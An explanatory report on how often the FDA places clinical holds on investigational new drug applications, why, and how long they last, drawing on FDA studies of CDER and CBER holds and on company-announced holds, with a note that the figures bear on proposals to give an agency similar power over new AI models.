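# How often the FDA imposes clinical holds and how long they last

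## What a clinical hold is and how holds are counted

With few exceptions, anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must first submit an investigational new drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a trial proposed in an IND or suspends one that is already running. A hold need not end the project, since the applicant can answer FDA's objections and get permission to proceed. How often FDA imposes holds and how long they last are relevant to anyone who wants to give a government agency similar power over new AI models.

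### The application and the thirty days

The company, institution or researcher responsible for a trial is its sponsor. Part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, online as eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, sets out what the sponsor must put in an IND. FDA requires a protocol for each planned study, the results of laboratory and animal tests, and a summary of any earlier use in humans. It also requires a description of what the drug contains, how the sponsor makes it, and how pure and stable it is. This information about product quality is known as "chemistry, manufacturing and controls" (CMC).

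Trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 introduces the drug into humans, generally 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 may enroll several thousand. The FDA concentrates on safety when it reviews a Phase 1 study. In the later phases, it also considers whether the study is scientifically sound enough to support a decision on approval.

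FDA does not have to approve a trial for it to begin. Unless FDA imposes a hold, an initial IND goes into effect thirty days after FDA receives it, or sooner if FDA tells the sponsor to go ahead. During the thirty-day review, FDA may comment on the file or ask for more data, but the sponsor does not have to comply unless FDA also orders a hold. Emergency research on patients who cannot give consent is an exception and requires FDA's written authorization.

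The thirty-day wait applies only to the initial IND. Once the IND is in effect, a sponsor can start a new study as soon as it has sent FDA the protocol and received approval from an institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research on human subjects. FDA can still put the new study on hold, but counts of what happens to initial INDs will not include that hold.

In April 2026 FDA asked Congress to create a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway" as an alternative to the IND for some Phase 1 trials. *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (Karst, 2026) lists it as one of 27 legislative proposals. The pathway needs an act of Congress, and there is no sign that it had taken effect by December 2026. BioCentury (2026) reported that a trial-reform bill that might include such changes was not due for reintroduction until early 2027.

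A separate program, the Expedited IND Pilot, opened in September 2026. It lets selected sponsors work with outside research institutions and submit an IND in pieces. FDA's June proposal for the pilot kept the agency's power to impose holds, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* describes the aim as changing what happens before the thirty days start. In April, Martin Makary, then FDA's commissioner, put the average time from a sponsor's first request for advice on an IND to permission to begin at about 380 days, according to Cooley. The waiting before the thirty days start doesn't count as time on hold.

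### The grounds for a hold

FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial if it finds that:

- the subjects face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the doctors who would run the trial lack the training or experience for it;
- the investigator brochure, which tells those doctors what is known about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks; or
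- the drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the sponsor has shut out men or women able to have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

All of these apply to Phase 2 and 3 trials too, and FDA may also hold such a trial if its design is clearly too weak to meet its stated objectives. Other rules cover special cases such as expanded access, in which patients receive an unapproved drug as treatment, and trials without adequate controls.

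Under the fourth ground, FDA can impose a hold without showing that a drug is dangerous if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risks. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives several examples, such as impurities that the sponsor has not described well enough for anyone to assess the hazard, or animal studies that do not support the proposed dose or length of treatment. Other examples concern the trial plan. If a drug might set off a sudden and unpredictable reaction, FDA may object to a plan that doses every subject at the same time. *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials* (Hwang, 2026), a statement to Congress, describes a 2006 first-in-human study in which six healthy volunteers had such a reaction, with catastrophic inflammation within 90 minutes of a single dose.

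A full hold stops all clinical work under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some of it. For example, FDA might block one of two planned trials, or allow the low doses in a trial and forbid the high ones. The regulation uses neither term and provides only that an order may apply to one or more of the studies under an IND. If a trial placed on hold is already running, the sponsor may not start any new subjects on the drug, and patients who are taking it should stop unless FDA permits them to continue for their own safety. A count that combines full and partial holds therefore includes both cases in which all clinical work stopped and cases in which most of it continued.

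### One application from submission to release

Suppose a company called Marlow wants to test a new tablet on forty healthy volunteers. The FDA receives Marlow's initial IND on 2 March. If the FDA does nothing, the trial may begin on 1 April.

In the third week a reviewer calls to say that the protocol has no blood test for liver damage, although the drug injured the livers of rats. Marlow adds the test, which resolves the matter. The regulation commits FDA to try to resolve such problems with the sponsor before it issues a hold order, unless patients are exposed to immediate and serious risk. A defect that the sponsor fixes in time isn't counted as a hold, so any hold rate will understate how often FDA's reviewers find something wrong.

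The tablets are a harder problem. Marlow's data show that they start to break down after two weeks, but the trial would last eight. On 30 March, two days before the trial could have begun, the FDA phones Marlow with a hold order. Time on hold runs from that day until the day the FDA tells the company it may proceed. The FDA must send a written explanation within thirty days of the order, and Marlow gets its letter on 20 April. The company changes the formula, tests the new tablets, and on 28 July submits a complete response, answering every issue in the hold order. (This is different from a "complete response letter", which the FDA sends when it declines to approve a drug for sale.) The FDA has thirty days to answer, and it lifts the hold on 25 August.

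Marlow's time on hold is 148 days, made up of 120 days of sponsor's time, for preparing the response, and 28 days of FDA's time, for reviewing it. This division slightly overstates how long Marlow spent on the response, since the company was waiting for FDA's letter for the first three weeks. Time on hold also differs slightly from the delay to the trial. Marlow could have started on 1 April without the hold, so the trial was delayed by 146 days. If FDA had ordered the hold on day 10 and released it on the same date in August, time on hold would have been 18 days longer, but the delay would have been the same.

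If FDA had found the new tablets no better than the old ones, it would have kept the hold in place and Marlow would have had to try again. Another 40 days of work and 30 days of review would have brought the time on hold to 218 days, 160 of them with Marlow and 58 with FDA. Even if FDA had answered late, Marlow could not have gone ahead with the trial, because a trial on hold stays stopped until FDA lifts the hold.

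Some holds never end in release. A sponsor may withdraw its IND at any time. If every study under an IND has been on hold for a year, FDA may move the IND to inactive status, and after five years of inactivity it may terminate the IND. Abandoned applications have no release date, so an average time on hold for released applications leaves them out. Some of them probably had the most difficult problems to fix.

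### Three counts that are easy to confuse

The share of initial INDs that FDA holds during the first thirty days is a proper rate. Marlow's application counts toward the total whatever happens to it, and it counts as held because of the order of 30 March. The best-known such figure is 8.9%, from an FDA study of applications in fiscal year 2013. This rate is useful to a sponsor about to file its first IND for a drug, but it does not measure how likely FDA is to stop the trial a year later, after a patient has fallen ill.

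FDA's yearly total of holds includes both holds on new applications and holds on trials already under way, some of them under INDs that FDA received many years earlier. Dividing that total by the number of new INDs in the same year does not give a hold rate, because the total also counts holds on older INDs.

Far more INDs have activity in a given year than are newly received. FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), which handles most drugs, received 1,855 new INDs in 2024 and 1,960 in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* reports for those years. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity* lists 15,124 INDs with activity in 2025. All three figures exclude expanded access INDs, biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs already on sale), and INDs that FDA had not yet classed as commercial or research. They also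 exclude INDs at the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER), which handles vaccines and cell and gene therapies.

| CDER count | Commercial | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New INDs, 2024 | 1,139 | 716 | 1,855 |
| New INDs, 2025 | 1,210 | 750 | 1,960 |
| INDs with activity, 2025 | 9,932 | 5,192 | 15,124 |

FDA's *INDs with Activity* defines an IND as having activity in a given year if it is new that year, or if it is older and FDA received at least one document for it. The count includes 1,960 new INDs and 13,164 older ones, nearly seven older INDs for every new one. Trials under any of these INDs could in principle be placed on clinical hold.

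In a hypothetical year, FDA receives 2,000 new INDs and holds 180 of them in the initial review, a rate of 9%. It also orders 140 holds on older INDs. Dividing all 320 holds by the 2,000 new INDs gives 16%, but this is not the chance of a hold for either new or older INDs. The calculation counts the holds on older INDs but leaves that much larger group out of the denominator.

Dividing the number of holds by the 15,124 INDs with activity does not give the rate of holds on running trials either. An IND is counted as active if FDA receives a single document for it, even a routine annual report, so the count can include INDs under which nobody is taking the drug. One IND may also cover several trials and receive more than one hold in a year. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many trials were in progress and for how long, and neither FDA count includes that information. The annual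 totals can still show whether holds have become more or less common, provided that FDA counts them the same way each year and the comparison accounts for changes in the number of INDs.

Companies also announce some holds themselves. A publicly traded company will usually tell investors when FDA stops work on its leading drug and when FDA lets it resume. These statements give the drug's name, the dates and often part of the reason, none of which appears in a yearly total. However, they are a poor guide to how often holds occur. More than a third of CDER's new INDs in 2025 were research INDs, which come mostly from universities, hospitals and individual doctors with no shareholders to inform. Private companies can also keep holds quiet. Even a publicly traded company may not mention a hold it expects to resolve in a few weeks, so the announced cases are probably skewed towards long and serious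 holds.

### Why the public record is thin

Outsiders cannot fill these gaps from FDA's files, because INDs are confidential and FDA does not publish individual hold letters. They have no public list of applications to sample from, and they cannot check a company's account of its hold against FDA's letter. Sponsors have an interest in keeping INDs confidential, since an IND describes how a drug is made and what the company plans to test next.

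The secrecy also hurts sponsors, because each must discover for itself the mistakes that others have already made. Hwang, a physician and policy researcher at Harvard, asked Congress in July 2026 to have FDA disclose the reasons for holds on early-stage trials, with a summary of the steps that resolved them. He also suggested that FDA publish regular reports on the deficiencies that most often lead to holds in first-in-human and Phase 1 trials. FDA has moved to release the letters in which it declines to approve a drug, and its budget request asks Congress to allow the disclosure of certain information in them. The request does not cover hold letters. For now, the evidence on holds comes from a few studies by people with access to FDA's files, the totals the agency chooses to release, and what companies tell their investors.

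## The FDA study of new applications in fiscal year 2013

Two FDA researchers measured how often the agency stops a drug trial before it starts. They checked what happened in the first thirty days to each of the 1,410 initial INDs that CDER received in fiscal year 2013 (October 2012 to September 2013). The 8.9% hold rate comes from their results, published in 2016. Because they worked at the FDA, they could read hold letters that outsiders never see. They included every application, so an unannounced university project counts as much as a listed company's leading drug.

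### How the researchers sorted the holds

The researchers sorted the objections in the FDA's hold letters into three groups: product quality, animal toxicology and clinical issues. A clinical issue is a problem with the plan for the human trial, such as the dose, the choice of patients, or how doctors will watch for side effects. If a letter contained objections of more than one kind, they counted the application under each. They also recorded whether the sponsor was a company or a research institution, and whether the disease was rare or common. US law generally treats a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States.

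They then checked whether each application on hold had become active within a year of its own hold date. A hold from September 2013 therefore had as much time to end as one from November 2012. A single cut-off date for the whole group would have given later holds less time to end, making them look harder to resolve than they were.

If a letter lists both a missing test result and a poor animal study, the researchers count both, though the FDA might have allowed the application to proceed if it had only one of those problems. Their counts therefore show how often each kind of problem appears in applications on hold, but not how many holds sponsors would have avoided by eliminating that problem.

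### How many applications FDA held

The FDA put 125 of the 1,410 applications on hold, or about one in eleven. Some of the other 1,285 may also have had faults. The FDA may have persuaded some sponsors to make changes during the thirty days, as it did with Marlow's blood test, and a sponsor that expects a hold can withdraw its application first.

The 8.9% figure needs no margin of error as a record of fiscal year 2013, but it is a rougher guide to other years. Even if the FDA's standards and the quality of applications never changed, the rate in groups of this size would vary by chance between about 7.4% and 10.4% in 19 years out of 20.

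| | Rare diseases | Other diseases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial INDs | 211 | 1,199 | 1,410 |
| Put on hold in the first thirty days | 25 (11.8%) | 100 (8.3%) | 125 (8.9%) |
| Released within a year of the hold | 19 | 45 | 64 |
| Not released within a year | 6 | 55 | 61 |

The researchers saw no substantive difference between rare and common diseases in how often the FDA imposed holds or why, although the rate was about 1.4 times as high for rare diseases. With only 25 holds in the smaller group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten, so there are too few data to establish a difference or rule one out.

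Of the applications put on hold, FDA released 76% of those for rare diseases within a year, but only 45% of the others. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The sponsors of rare disease drugs may have been more determined to continue, or FDA may have been more willing to help them, but the counts don't show which. Although rare disease applications were somewhat more likely to be put on hold, 2.8% of all rare disease applications were held for at least a year, compared with 4.6% of all others.

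### Commercial and research sponsors

The study also gives 4.3% for commercial sponsors and 4.6% for research sponsors. Both are percentages of all 1,410 applications, not hold rates within each group. If they were hold rates within each group, the overall rate would lie between them, but it was 8.9%, which is their sum. They correspond to 60 commercial and 65 research applications on hold, the only pair of whole numbers that adds up to 125 and rounds to the published percentages.

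Calculating a hold rate for each group requires the number of applications each group submitted. For 2015, FDA counted 799 new commercial INDs and 765 new research INDs at CDER. If the 1,410 applications divided in the same proportions, about 720 were commercial and 690 were research, and FDA held about 8.3% of the commercial applications and 9.4% of the research applications. A company that took 4.3% as its chance of a hold would underestimate the risk by about half.

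These estimates fit the researchers' view that the type of sponsor made little difference, but they depend on the borrowed split between commercial and other applications. If fewer than 48% of the 2013 applications were commercial, commercial sponsors had the higher rate.

Later figures from CDER suggest a wider gap between research and commercial INDs. In *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues classified the quality problems in 147 commercial and 211 research INDs that CDER had put on hold between June 2016 and June 2021. If the two kinds of sponsor were still submitting applications in the same proportions as in 2015, research INDs went on hold about one and a half times as often as commercial ones. A university laboratory may well have more trouble than a drug company documenting how it makes a drug. But Chatterjee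 and colleagues drew on a little over 1,000 applications, far fewer than CDER receives in five years, and the gap could come from how they chose them.

### Why FDA imposed the holds

The abstract of the 2016 study lists product quality first among the reasons for holds, followed by clinical issues and then toxicology. In the body of the article, however, the researchers count clinical reasons in 67 of the 125 applications and product quality in 60. These counts add up to 127, so at least two applications had both kinds of problems.

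The rankings in the abstract and the body may both be right. A single application can have several quality defects, so product quality could come first in the abstract and second in the body if the abstract ranks individual defects and the body counts applications. The abstract's version is the one that has spread. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide to avoiding and answering holds, also calls product quality the most common reason and cites "FDA research". But product quality came second by number of applications in 2013, and a sponsor who relied on the abstract might spend too little time on the trial protocol.

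The quality problems included missing certificates of analysis, which report the results of tests on a particular batch of a drug, including what it contains and how pure it is. Without one, a reviewer can't be sure that the drug patients will take matches the description in the IND. If the manufacturer has already done the tests, the sponsor may only need to ask for the document. If nobody has done them, or if the batch fails, the sponsor may have to make the drug again.

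The toxicology objections concerned inadequate animal studies. A study can be inadequate because the animals received too little of the drug, or received it for too short a time, to support the dose planned for people. It can also be badly done, as in FDA's example of a sponsor that relies on studies done outside the official standards for laboratory work, in which nobody followed up a sign of harm. The sponsor may need to run a new study or lower the dose to one the existing data can support, because rewriting the application will not fix these problems.

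Most of the clinical objections were about weak safeguards in the protocol. Safeguards protect the trial's participants, and include tests for early signs of organ damage, rules for when to stop giving the drug, and limits on who may enroll. FDA gives the example of a protocol that doesn't monitor for toxic effects the drug has already shown. A sponsor can often fix such a protocol just by revising it, for example to add a test or lower a dose, unless it disagrees with FDA about whether the change is necessary.

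Few of the clinical objections arose from harm the drug had already done to people, partly because the study covered initial INDs, which are often submitted before anyone has taken the drug. The FDA based most of these objections on what might go wrong and on what the sponsor had failed to plan for.

### How long the holds lasted

The FDA released 64 of the 125 applications from hold within a year. Those 64 spent a median of 111 days on hold, ranging from 32 to 341 days. Marlow's hold of 148 days would have been longer than the median.

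The median of 111 days excludes the 61 applications that FDA did not release within the year, which had the longest holds. People who quote the figure tend to leave this out. If five trials are on hold, and three resume after 40, 100 and 150 days while two never resume, the median is 100 days for the three that resumed. For all five it is 150 days, because the two that never resumed count as the longest holds.

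The same correction can be applied to the 2013 holds without guessing when the remaining 61 ended. The median of the 125 holds is the 63rd shortest, which is the second longest of the 64 that the FDA lifted within the year. The published figures show only that it lasted between 111 and 341 days, but as the second longest of 64, it was probably much closer to 341.

The FDA had released only about a quarter of all the applications on hold by 111 days, the reported median, and 51% by the end of the year. The median therefore does not mean that a sponsor who has just received a hold order has an even chance of release within 111 days.

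The researchers correctly state that most holds ended within a year, but the majority was narrow, at 64 of 125. FDA released 45 of the 100 applications for common diseases within a year, so the median hold in that group lasted more than a year. For rare diseases, it released 19 of 25 within a year, so the median hold was shorter than a year.

The average is harder to correct than the median because it depends on how long the 61 remaining holds lasted, but a range can be calculated for the average time on hold in the first year. The 61 applications were on hold for all 365 days. The other 64 were on hold for an average of between 76 and 221 days, the widest limits that a median of 111 days and a range of 32 to 341 days allow. The average for all 125 applications was therefore between about 217 and 291 days. Any time on hold after the first year would add to this.

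FDA did not necessarily block all 61 trials for good. Some may have resumed later, for example on day 400. In other cases the sponsor may have run out of money, or lost interest in the drug for reasons unrelated to FDA, and never sent a complete response. If a sponsor withdrew its IND after two months, the hold ended but the trial never got permission to proceed, so it belongs among the longest holds when calculating the median. A company that kept trying to fix a problem might do so faster than these figures suggest. But all 61 should stay in the count when measuring what happened to projects after FDA stopped them.

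### Whether holds cause much delay

The two researchers concluded that holds do little to delay drug development overall. The great majority of sponsors could proceed after the thirty-day review, and most of the rest could within a year. The researchers also thought that sponsors could avoid many holds by following existing guidance.

About 91% of applications went through the initial review without a hold. Even a long delay to the remaining 9% would make only a modest difference to how quickly CDER's new drugs, taken together, reach human trials.

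The study is weaker on applications that did go on hold. Its statement that "most became active within a year" sounds more reassuring than it should, since nearly half did not. The delay affects only a few sponsors, but it affects them severely. For a small company with one drug and enough money for eighteen months, losing most of a year may mean the end of the drug. Patients who hope to enroll in a particular trial are in much the same position, and they aren't helped by the roughly ten other applications FDA let through for each one it held. Even the average delay per application, the figure most favorable to the researchers' view, depends on what one assumes about the 61.

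The rate is also low partly because sponsors work to avoid holds. They run extra animal studies, ask FDA for advice, and delay submitting until the application looks safe. The study doesn't count this time, which can be long. Makary gave 380 days as the average from a first request for advice to permission to begin, more than three times the median length of holds that ended in release. Much of this preparation would be sensible even if FDA had no power to stop a trial, but sponsors do some of it to avoid holds.

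The claim that many holds are avoidable fits the reasons in the letters. Sponsors can learn from the guidance that FDA expects test results for each batch, so a sponsor that leaves them out is mostly to blame for the hold. The claim is less convincing for toxicology, where reasonable scientists can disagree about how much animal data is enough for a given dose. Even if every sponsor read the guidance, the rate would not necessarily fall to almost nothing, because reviewers who spent less time on missing documents would have more time for difficult questions.

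The study includes no estimate of how much harm the holds prevented. The delay was justified for any of the 125 trials that would have injured volunteers, but it provided only reassurance for those that would have gone well without changes. Nobody can tell from the hold letters how many trials were of each kind, because the trials were never run in their original form.

### One year at one center

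The study followed only applications from fiscal year 2013, when CDER's reviewers imposed and lifted holds under a 1998 manual that FDA (2018) has since revised. Between 2015 and 2025, new INDs at CDER rose by a quarter, from 1,564 to 1,960 by FDA's count. All of the growth came from commercial sponsors, whose applications increased by about half, while those from research sponsors fell slightly. If research INDs go on hold more often, as the later quality figures suggest they might, this shift alone would tend to lower the overall hold rate, though stricter review or more unusual drugs could raise it.

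CDER is also only one of the centers that review INDs. CBER put 26% of INDs on hold in fiscal year 2021 and 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). Christopher Joneckis, the CBER official who presented the figures, credited the decline partly to earlier talks between the center and sponsors. CBER's rate fell by two thirds in about three years, so 8.9% can't be assumed to hold for other centers or years, even though CBER's latest figure is close to it.

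The researchers looked only at the first thirty days, so their rate leaves out later holds on the same applications. The share of these INDs that FDA puts on hold at some point is therefore at least 8.9%, and probably higher. The reasons for later holds are likely to differ too, since by then patients have taken the drug and may have been harmed by it. The median of 111 days does not apply to later holds either. A sponsor may be able to satisfy FDA before a trial starts with a missing document or a better protocol, but after a death in a running trial it may first have to find out whether the drug was the cause.

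## Cancer drugs and cell and gene therapies

Several groups of researchers have studied holds on cancer drugs and on cell and gene therapies. A cell therapy puts living cells into the patient, and a gene therapy delivers genetic material, usually inside a modified virus. CBER reviews both, while CDER reviews most other cancer drugs. Some researchers used FDA's own files, as in the 2013 study, and others collected holds that companies had announced. The reasons for holds differ greatly between the two kinds of sample.

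### Holds in FDA's files

The main source for cancer drugs is *An FDA Analysis of Clinical Hold Deficiencies Affecting Investigational New Drug Applications for Oncology Products* (2020), which covers INDs submitted from 2014 to 2017. FDA put 75 of 956 products (7.8%) on hold, according to *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), the Awesome Capital blog's copy of a Medscape article. That rate is about one percentage point below the 8.9% for all of CDER's initial INDs in fiscal year 2013, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

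But the two rates may measure different things. FDA imposed 50 of the 75 holds before a Phase 1 trial began. The other 25 may include both holds on new INDs for drugs going straight into a later phase and holds on trials already under way. If all 25 were on trials already under way, only the first 50 should be compared with the 2013 study. The cancer rate would then be 5.2%, which is too far below 8.9% for chance to explain the difference.

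A lower hold rate for cancer drugs would not be surprising, because FDA accepts more risk when patients are likely to die of their disease. The international guideline ICH S9 allows more flexibility in animal testing for cancer drugs. Participants at a March 2026 roundtable wanted FDA to apply the same logic to other grave illnesses, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026). Congress created the foundation to support FDA's work, and a biotechnology trade association paid for the meeting.

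Before Phase 1, FDA's questions usually concerned safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising the dose, or which patients could enroll. Bioprocess Online's *Executing A Smooth IND Submission (And Avoiding Clinical Holds)* (2023) reports that clinical objections were the most common overall, ahead of problems with product quality and animal studies. FDA most often ordered holds on first-in-human trials and on trials run by sponsors with little experience.

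The starting dose is especially hard to set for cancer drugs that stimulate the immune system. Sponsors usually calculate a starting dose from the doses that harmed animals. For these drugs, Wearne (2024), in *Overview of CDER Nonclinical Resources and Guidance for Approaching First-in-Human (FIH) Studies*, points sponsors to a more cautious method of starting near the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect. Wearne, who leads a team of FDA toxicology reviewers, also warns that FDA won't agree to a specific starting dose at a meeting before the IND is submitted. A sponsor may therefore learn that its dose is too high only during the thirty-day review.

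Accounts of the 2020 study do not include times to release, so it helps little in estimating delay. Its single hold rate for cancer drugs also combines very different products. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 254 INDs for plant-based cancer products that FDA received through 2020. FDA let 69% of them proceed after the first thirty days, while 26% ended in a hold or a withdrawal. That 26% is more than three times the hold rate for cancer drugs in general, though including withdrawals inflates it.

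*Investigational new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Wonnacott, Lavoie and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the hold letters that the responsible office at CBER had sent to sponsors of cell and gene therapies. It classified every deficiency, counted how often each occurred, and found similar ones across applications. Like the 2013 study, it includes holds that no company ever announced. But a sample of hold letters leaves out the applications that FDA let through, so it cannot produce a hold rate by itself, and the abstract reports none. The study was also published nine years before the first approval of a CAR T cell therapy, in which a laboratory re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer.

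MasterControl's *One Patient. One Batch. No Second Chances* reports a more recent rate, with the FDA putting about one in five of the 585 cell and gene therapy INDs from 2021 to 2023 on hold in the initial review. The figure deserves some caution because MasterControl sells manufacturing software and took it from a trade magazine, but it falls between CBER's overall rates of 26% in fiscal year 2021 and 8.4% in early fiscal year 2024.

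The risks of the products may not explain all of these holds. Kweder and Hilscher (2024), in *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies*, point out that the sponsors are often academics or small companies with little experience of FDA's rules. They add that Peter Marks, then CBER's director, attributed part of the increase to the volume of applications, which CBER had too few reviewers to handle comfortably. A reviewer without time to resolve a problem with the sponsor within thirty days may order a hold instead. FDA planned to hire 132 more reviewers for these therapies but had trouble recruiting them because biotechnology companies pay better.

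The poster by Chatterjee and colleagues on product quality problems also draws on FDA's files, but it gives no usable rate for CDER. Dividing its 358 INDs on hold by the "over 1000" applications it examined gives about 36%. That is four times the 2013 rate for holds of every kind, which is not believable. Perhaps the 358 are all of CDER's quality holds in the five years the poster covers. At the 2015 pace, CDER would have received about 7,800 new INDs in that time, so the rate would be 4.6%, close to the 4.3% of applications that drew quality objections in 2013. The match is encouraging, but the abstract does not confirm that the 358 are all of CDER's quality holds.

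Studies of such holds are more informative about their causes. For conventional drugs, the Reagan-Udall Foundation lists missing batch analyses, loose specifications, and too little evidence that the trial batches will remain stable, which was Marlow's problem. For biologics, common defects include poor specifications for potency and purity and inadequate steps to remove viruses.

### Holds that companies announced

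Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, found 39 publicly disclosed holds on early cancer trials from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 29 were for toxicity, seven for product quality and three for other reasons. The median time to resolution was 74 days for toxicity holds and 108 days for product quality holds.

The main weakness of this preprint is its small sample. If all seven product quality holds ended, the median is the length of the fourth longest, and one or two different cases could have moved it by weeks. It is also unclear from the abstract how the preprint handled holds that had not ended. Leaving them out would make the median too short, as it did in the 2013 study.

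A 2023 study took the same approach to cell and gene therapies and found 33 holds that companies had announced between January 2020 and December 2022, including nine on CAR T cell therapies and 20 on gene therapies delivered by two common types of virus. FDA had lifted about 80% of the 33 by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months, though some lasted more than 19 months. According to MasterControl, adverse events triggered roughly 70% of the holds, product quality 21% and gaps in the preclinical data 9%, which would be 23, seven and three holds.

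The Reagan-Udall Foundation seems to be citing this study when it reports that product quality issues accounted for 21% of holds on cell and gene therapy INDs between 2020 and 2022 and took six months on average to resolve. The period and percentage match, and CPHI Online's *Clinical Holds in Cell & Gene Therapies* takes its figure of just over 21% from the 2023 study. But six months is roughly the average for all the holds in that sample. The product quality holds took 8.4 months, according to Kweder and Hilscher.

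The average of 6.2 months excludes the one-fifth of holds that the FDA had not lifted, some of which may have been recent. Kweder and Hilscher note that three trials resumed after a hold but stopped permanently soon afterwards.

Two other counts are less detailed. The consultancy Health Advances (2023) attributed 49 of 65 holds to clinical safety and 14 to manufacturing. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) describes a conference poster by Harish Venkatesh and Eunkoo Pacifici, who listed 94 holds on drugs of all kinds between January 2020 and January 2024. They attributed 48 to clinical data, 27 to manufacturing and 19 to preclinical data. The article gives an average duration of 6.2 months, the same as in the 2023 study. Venkatesh and Pacifici may have borrowed the number, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

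### Before and after the first dose

| Sample | Holds | Product quality | Clinical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial INDs at CDER, fiscal year 2013 | 125 | 60 (48%) | 67 (54%) |
| Snyder and colleagues: early cancer trials | 39 | 7 (18%) | 29 (74%) |
| 2023 study: cell and gene therapies | 33 | 7 (21%) | 23 (70%) |
| Health Advances | 65 | 14 (22%) | 49 (75%) |
| CGTLive: drugs of all kinds | 94 | 27 (29%) | 48 (51%) |

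Product quality problems turned up in almost half of the holds on new applications in 2013, but in only 18% to 29% of the holds in the other samples. (One hold could count under both headings in 2013, which raises those percentages somewhat. The other studies appear to have given each hold a single reason.)

The reasons differ more than the table shows, because "clinical" covers two different situations. In 2013, the clinical objections were mostly to weak safeguards in a plan that nobody had yet carried out. In the 2023 study, they were adverse events, meaning that a patient had fallen ill or died. So before the first dose, FDA mostly acts on gaps in the proposal, such as a batch without test results or a dose that the animal data don't support, while after patients have taken the drug, it mostly acts on harm to them.

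Holds on new applications are only partly a matter of paperwork and manufacturing. Clinical objections affected slightly more applications than product quality did in 2013, and they were also the most common reason for holds in the 2020 study of cancer drugs, where most of the holds preceded Phase 1. A starting dose that is too high endangers the first patient even if the sponsor can correct it by changing one line of the protocol.

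The timing of a hold also affects how much work stops. Helen Kim of Umoja Biopharma, quoted in Bioprocess Online, expects a hold on an initial IND to be a full one, since there is usually no other work under it that could continue. A partial hold is more likely when several studies are running and FDA objects to one of them. A full hold on a new application doesn't take any patients off treatment.

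Participants at the Reagan-Udall roundtable wanted FDA to issue a "notice of additional information required" instead of a "clinical hold" in these early cases when it only needs more information and nobody has taken the drug. The trial would still have to wait, but they thought the sponsor's reputation would suffer less. The change could sharply reduce FDA's count of clinical holds without making trials start sooner.

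### Why product quality holds last longer

Product quality holds lasted longest in both studies that compare durations. Snyder and colleagues found a median of 108 days for product quality holds and 74 days for toxicity holds. According to Kweder and Hilscher, the 2023 study found an average of 8.4 months for product quality holds and four to six months for other kinds. MasterControl reports a smaller gap, with product quality holds lasting 29% longer than those for adverse events.

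This evidence is thin because each study included about seven product quality holds, and a few may appear in both. An announced hold on an early CAR T trial for cancer in 2020 or 2021 would qualify for either sample. The figures support the order more strongly than the size of the gap.

There are good practical reasons to believe the order, though. After an adverse event, the sponsor has to find the cause and reduce the chance of a recurrence. Often a change to the protocol is enough. In the 2023 study, FDA required a protocol change in at least half of the cases where it lifted the hold, according to Awesome Capital. A new rule on who may enroll takes little time to write once the sponsor knows what caused the harm. Sometimes the drug turns out not to be the cause. FDA stopped enrollment in trials of the lymphoma drug lacutamab after a death in October 2023, and lifted the hold the following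 January after it and the company concluded that the drug was not responsible.

Fixing a manufacturing problem can require laboratory work that can't be sped up. Cell and gene therapies need a potency test, which shows whether a batch has its intended biological effect. CPHI Online's white paper, by the testing company Solvias, estimates three to six months to develop a custom test, four to six to check that it works reliably, and three to six to validate it in full, for a total of 10 to 18 months. A sponsor doesn't need a finished test for an early trial, because it can set broad limits at first and narrow them later. This may be why the average hold was shorter. Solvias sells these tests, so it has an interest in urging sponsors to start early, but the advice is reasonable.

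Other problems arise when a company changes how it makes the product. MasterControl gives the example of a move from a 10-liter process in Phase 1 to a 200-liter one in Phase 2. To show that the larger process yields the same product, the company needs measurements from the smaller one. If it never took them, it may have to generate the data while the trial is delayed.

The averages combine such cases with ones where the sponsor only has to send a missing document. In a sample of only seven holds, the average depends heavily on how many of each kind there are.

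FDA has since tried to require less manufacturing data at the start. Its *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications* covers first-in-human trials of conventional drugs. For example, a sponsor must give at least the active ingredient's name, structure and general properties. CBER announced its own flexibility for cell and gene therapies in January 2026. These changes could make product quality holds rarer than in any of the samples above, but much depends on how reviewers apply them. The roundtable participants complained that FDA's rules already allowed less manufacturing data in Phase 1, but that reviewers and sponsors applied them inconsistently.

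### Why announced holds cannot give a rate

Calculating a hold rate requires the total number of holds and the number of applications or trials that FDA could have put on hold. Announcements provide neither. Holds on universities and private companies mostly go unannounced, and nobody knows how many trials belonged to companies that would have announced a hold.

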